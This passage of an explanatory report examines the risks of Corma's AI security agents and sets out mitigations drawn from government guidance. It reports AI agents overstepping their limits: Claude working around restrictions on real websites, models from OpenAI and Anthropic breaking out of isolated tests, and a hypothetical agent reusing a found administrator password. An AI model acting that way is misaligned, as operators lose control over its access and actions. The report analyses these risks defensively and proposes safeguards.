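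Corma has a strong reason to want this data, because real telemetry is scarce and, as Forlini reported, the company plans to expand its training data. Customers would also benefit, since a model trained on an attack at one bank might recognise the same attack at another. A cautious customer could let Corma train only a private copy of the model, or replace names and addresses with codes before sharing logs.

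A company can also keep its telemetry on its own machines by running the model locally. Canale replaced Gemini 4 in his system with a local four-billion-parameter model. Like Gemini 4, it dismissed none of the 25 attacks it had to decide on, but it left 10.2 false alarms a day, compared with 5.8 for Gemini 4. Renting a chip for the local model cost about $190 for two days, compared with $2 for using Gemini 4. A larger company would get more use out of the chip, so the difference in cost per alert would be smaller.

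### Agents that overstep their instructions

An agent can cause harm even when nobody is trying to mislead it. In October 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, including some belonging to US government agencies, during tests and internal use. In most cases Claude had met a restriction and worked around it instead of stopping. Anthropic described the impact as minimal but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

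Such behaviour would be especially dangerous in a security agent, which may have powerful access and come across passwords in its work. Suppose the agent tries to remove a program from the payroll machine but lacks permission. It could use the administrator's password from the old script, just as the intruder did. Its goal would be legitimate, but the company would have lost control over who can enter the payroll system.

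In August the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) warned that agents may find shortcuts that achieve an objective but conflict with what the user wanted. The defender in the earlier example took such a shortcut when it disconnected all 100 machines to prevent a breach.

Written instructions are therefore a weak safeguard by themselves. A company should also set up the agent's accounts so that forbidden actions fail, and change any password the agent may have seen. Kang and colleagues recommend logging every action in a record the agent cannot alter. They also want operators to have at least two independent ways of stopping the agent, in case one fails.

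### The attacker created in training

If Corma uses self-play, as Sequoia suggests, it also has an attacking model that has practised hiding from security teams in copies of large companies' networks. Anyone who stole that model could use it to attack real companies, without the blocks that OpenAI or Anthropic place on their models.

The model could also do damage without being stolen. OpenAI's attack on Hugging Face and the smaller break-ins by Anthropic's models all began in tests that were supposed to have no access to the outside world, and both companies have far larger staffs than Corma.

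The most important precaution is to train the attacker on machines that have no connection to the internet, and to have outsiders check this. Corma should also store the attacker separately from the product, let very few people use it and delete versions that are no longer needed. It would have to protect the defending model too, because criminals with a stolen copy could practise attacks privately until one got past it, and the victim would not see the failed attempts. If Corma installs its model on customers' premises, as one product directory says it can, there will be more copies to protect.

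### What governments advise

Security agencies in the United States, Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom published the joint guidance on 1 May 2026. It covers AI agents in general. According to the American cybersecurity agency, CISA (2026), it advises organisations not to give agents broad or unrestricted access, especially to sensitive data or critical systems. The Australian Signals Directorate (2026) adds that organisations should introduce agents gradually and limit them to low-risk tasks.

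According to Cybersecurity Dive, the guidance also calls for human approval where "the cost of error is high", such as before an agent resets a system or deletes critical records. TinyFish's *Five Eyes to Enterprises* quotes the agencies' advice to put "resilience, reversibility and risk containment" ahead of efficiency until methods for testing agents mature.

Despite these risks, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) encouraged organisations in July to keep adopting AI to improve their cybersecurity. It recommended starting with clearly defined, lower-risk uses and giving agents more freedom later.

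Corma's description of its product fits this advice poorly. It says its agents can work in "virtually every area" of defensive cybersecurity, and six weeks after launch the agents were already in use at companies in healthcare and critical infrastructure. Those customers may have limited the agents to reading logs at first, but neither they nor Corma has said so.

### What Corma has disclosed

Corma and Sequoia have said little about how customers control the agents:

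| Subject | What they have said | What they have not said |
|---|---|---|
| Approval | One security chief confirmed an action before the agent took it | Which actions need approval, and who decides |
| Permissions | Agents work through customers' existing tools and in many areas of security | What an agent can change, and how a customer can stop it |
| Customers' data | Agents "continuously learn the environment around them" | Whether logs from one customer help train the model that others use |
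| Attacking model | Self-play suits cyber defence, according to Sequoia | Whether Corma has such a model, and how it protects it |
| Mistakes | Nothing | How often agents isolate the wrong machine |

Sequoia's two customer stories also leave the approval rules unclear. The agent on the watch asked before it acted, but Sequoia doesn't say whether anyone approved the removal of an intruder during the agents' first hour at another company. A newly deployed agent has little information about which machines are essential to the company, so letting it act alone then would be risky.

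Corma may well settle these matters in its contracts, since a bank or hospital would presumably insist on it. But it could publish the number of wrongful shutdowns without revealing anything about its customers. Wrongful shutdowns are much easier to count than missed intrusions, because people usually notice when their machine stops working.
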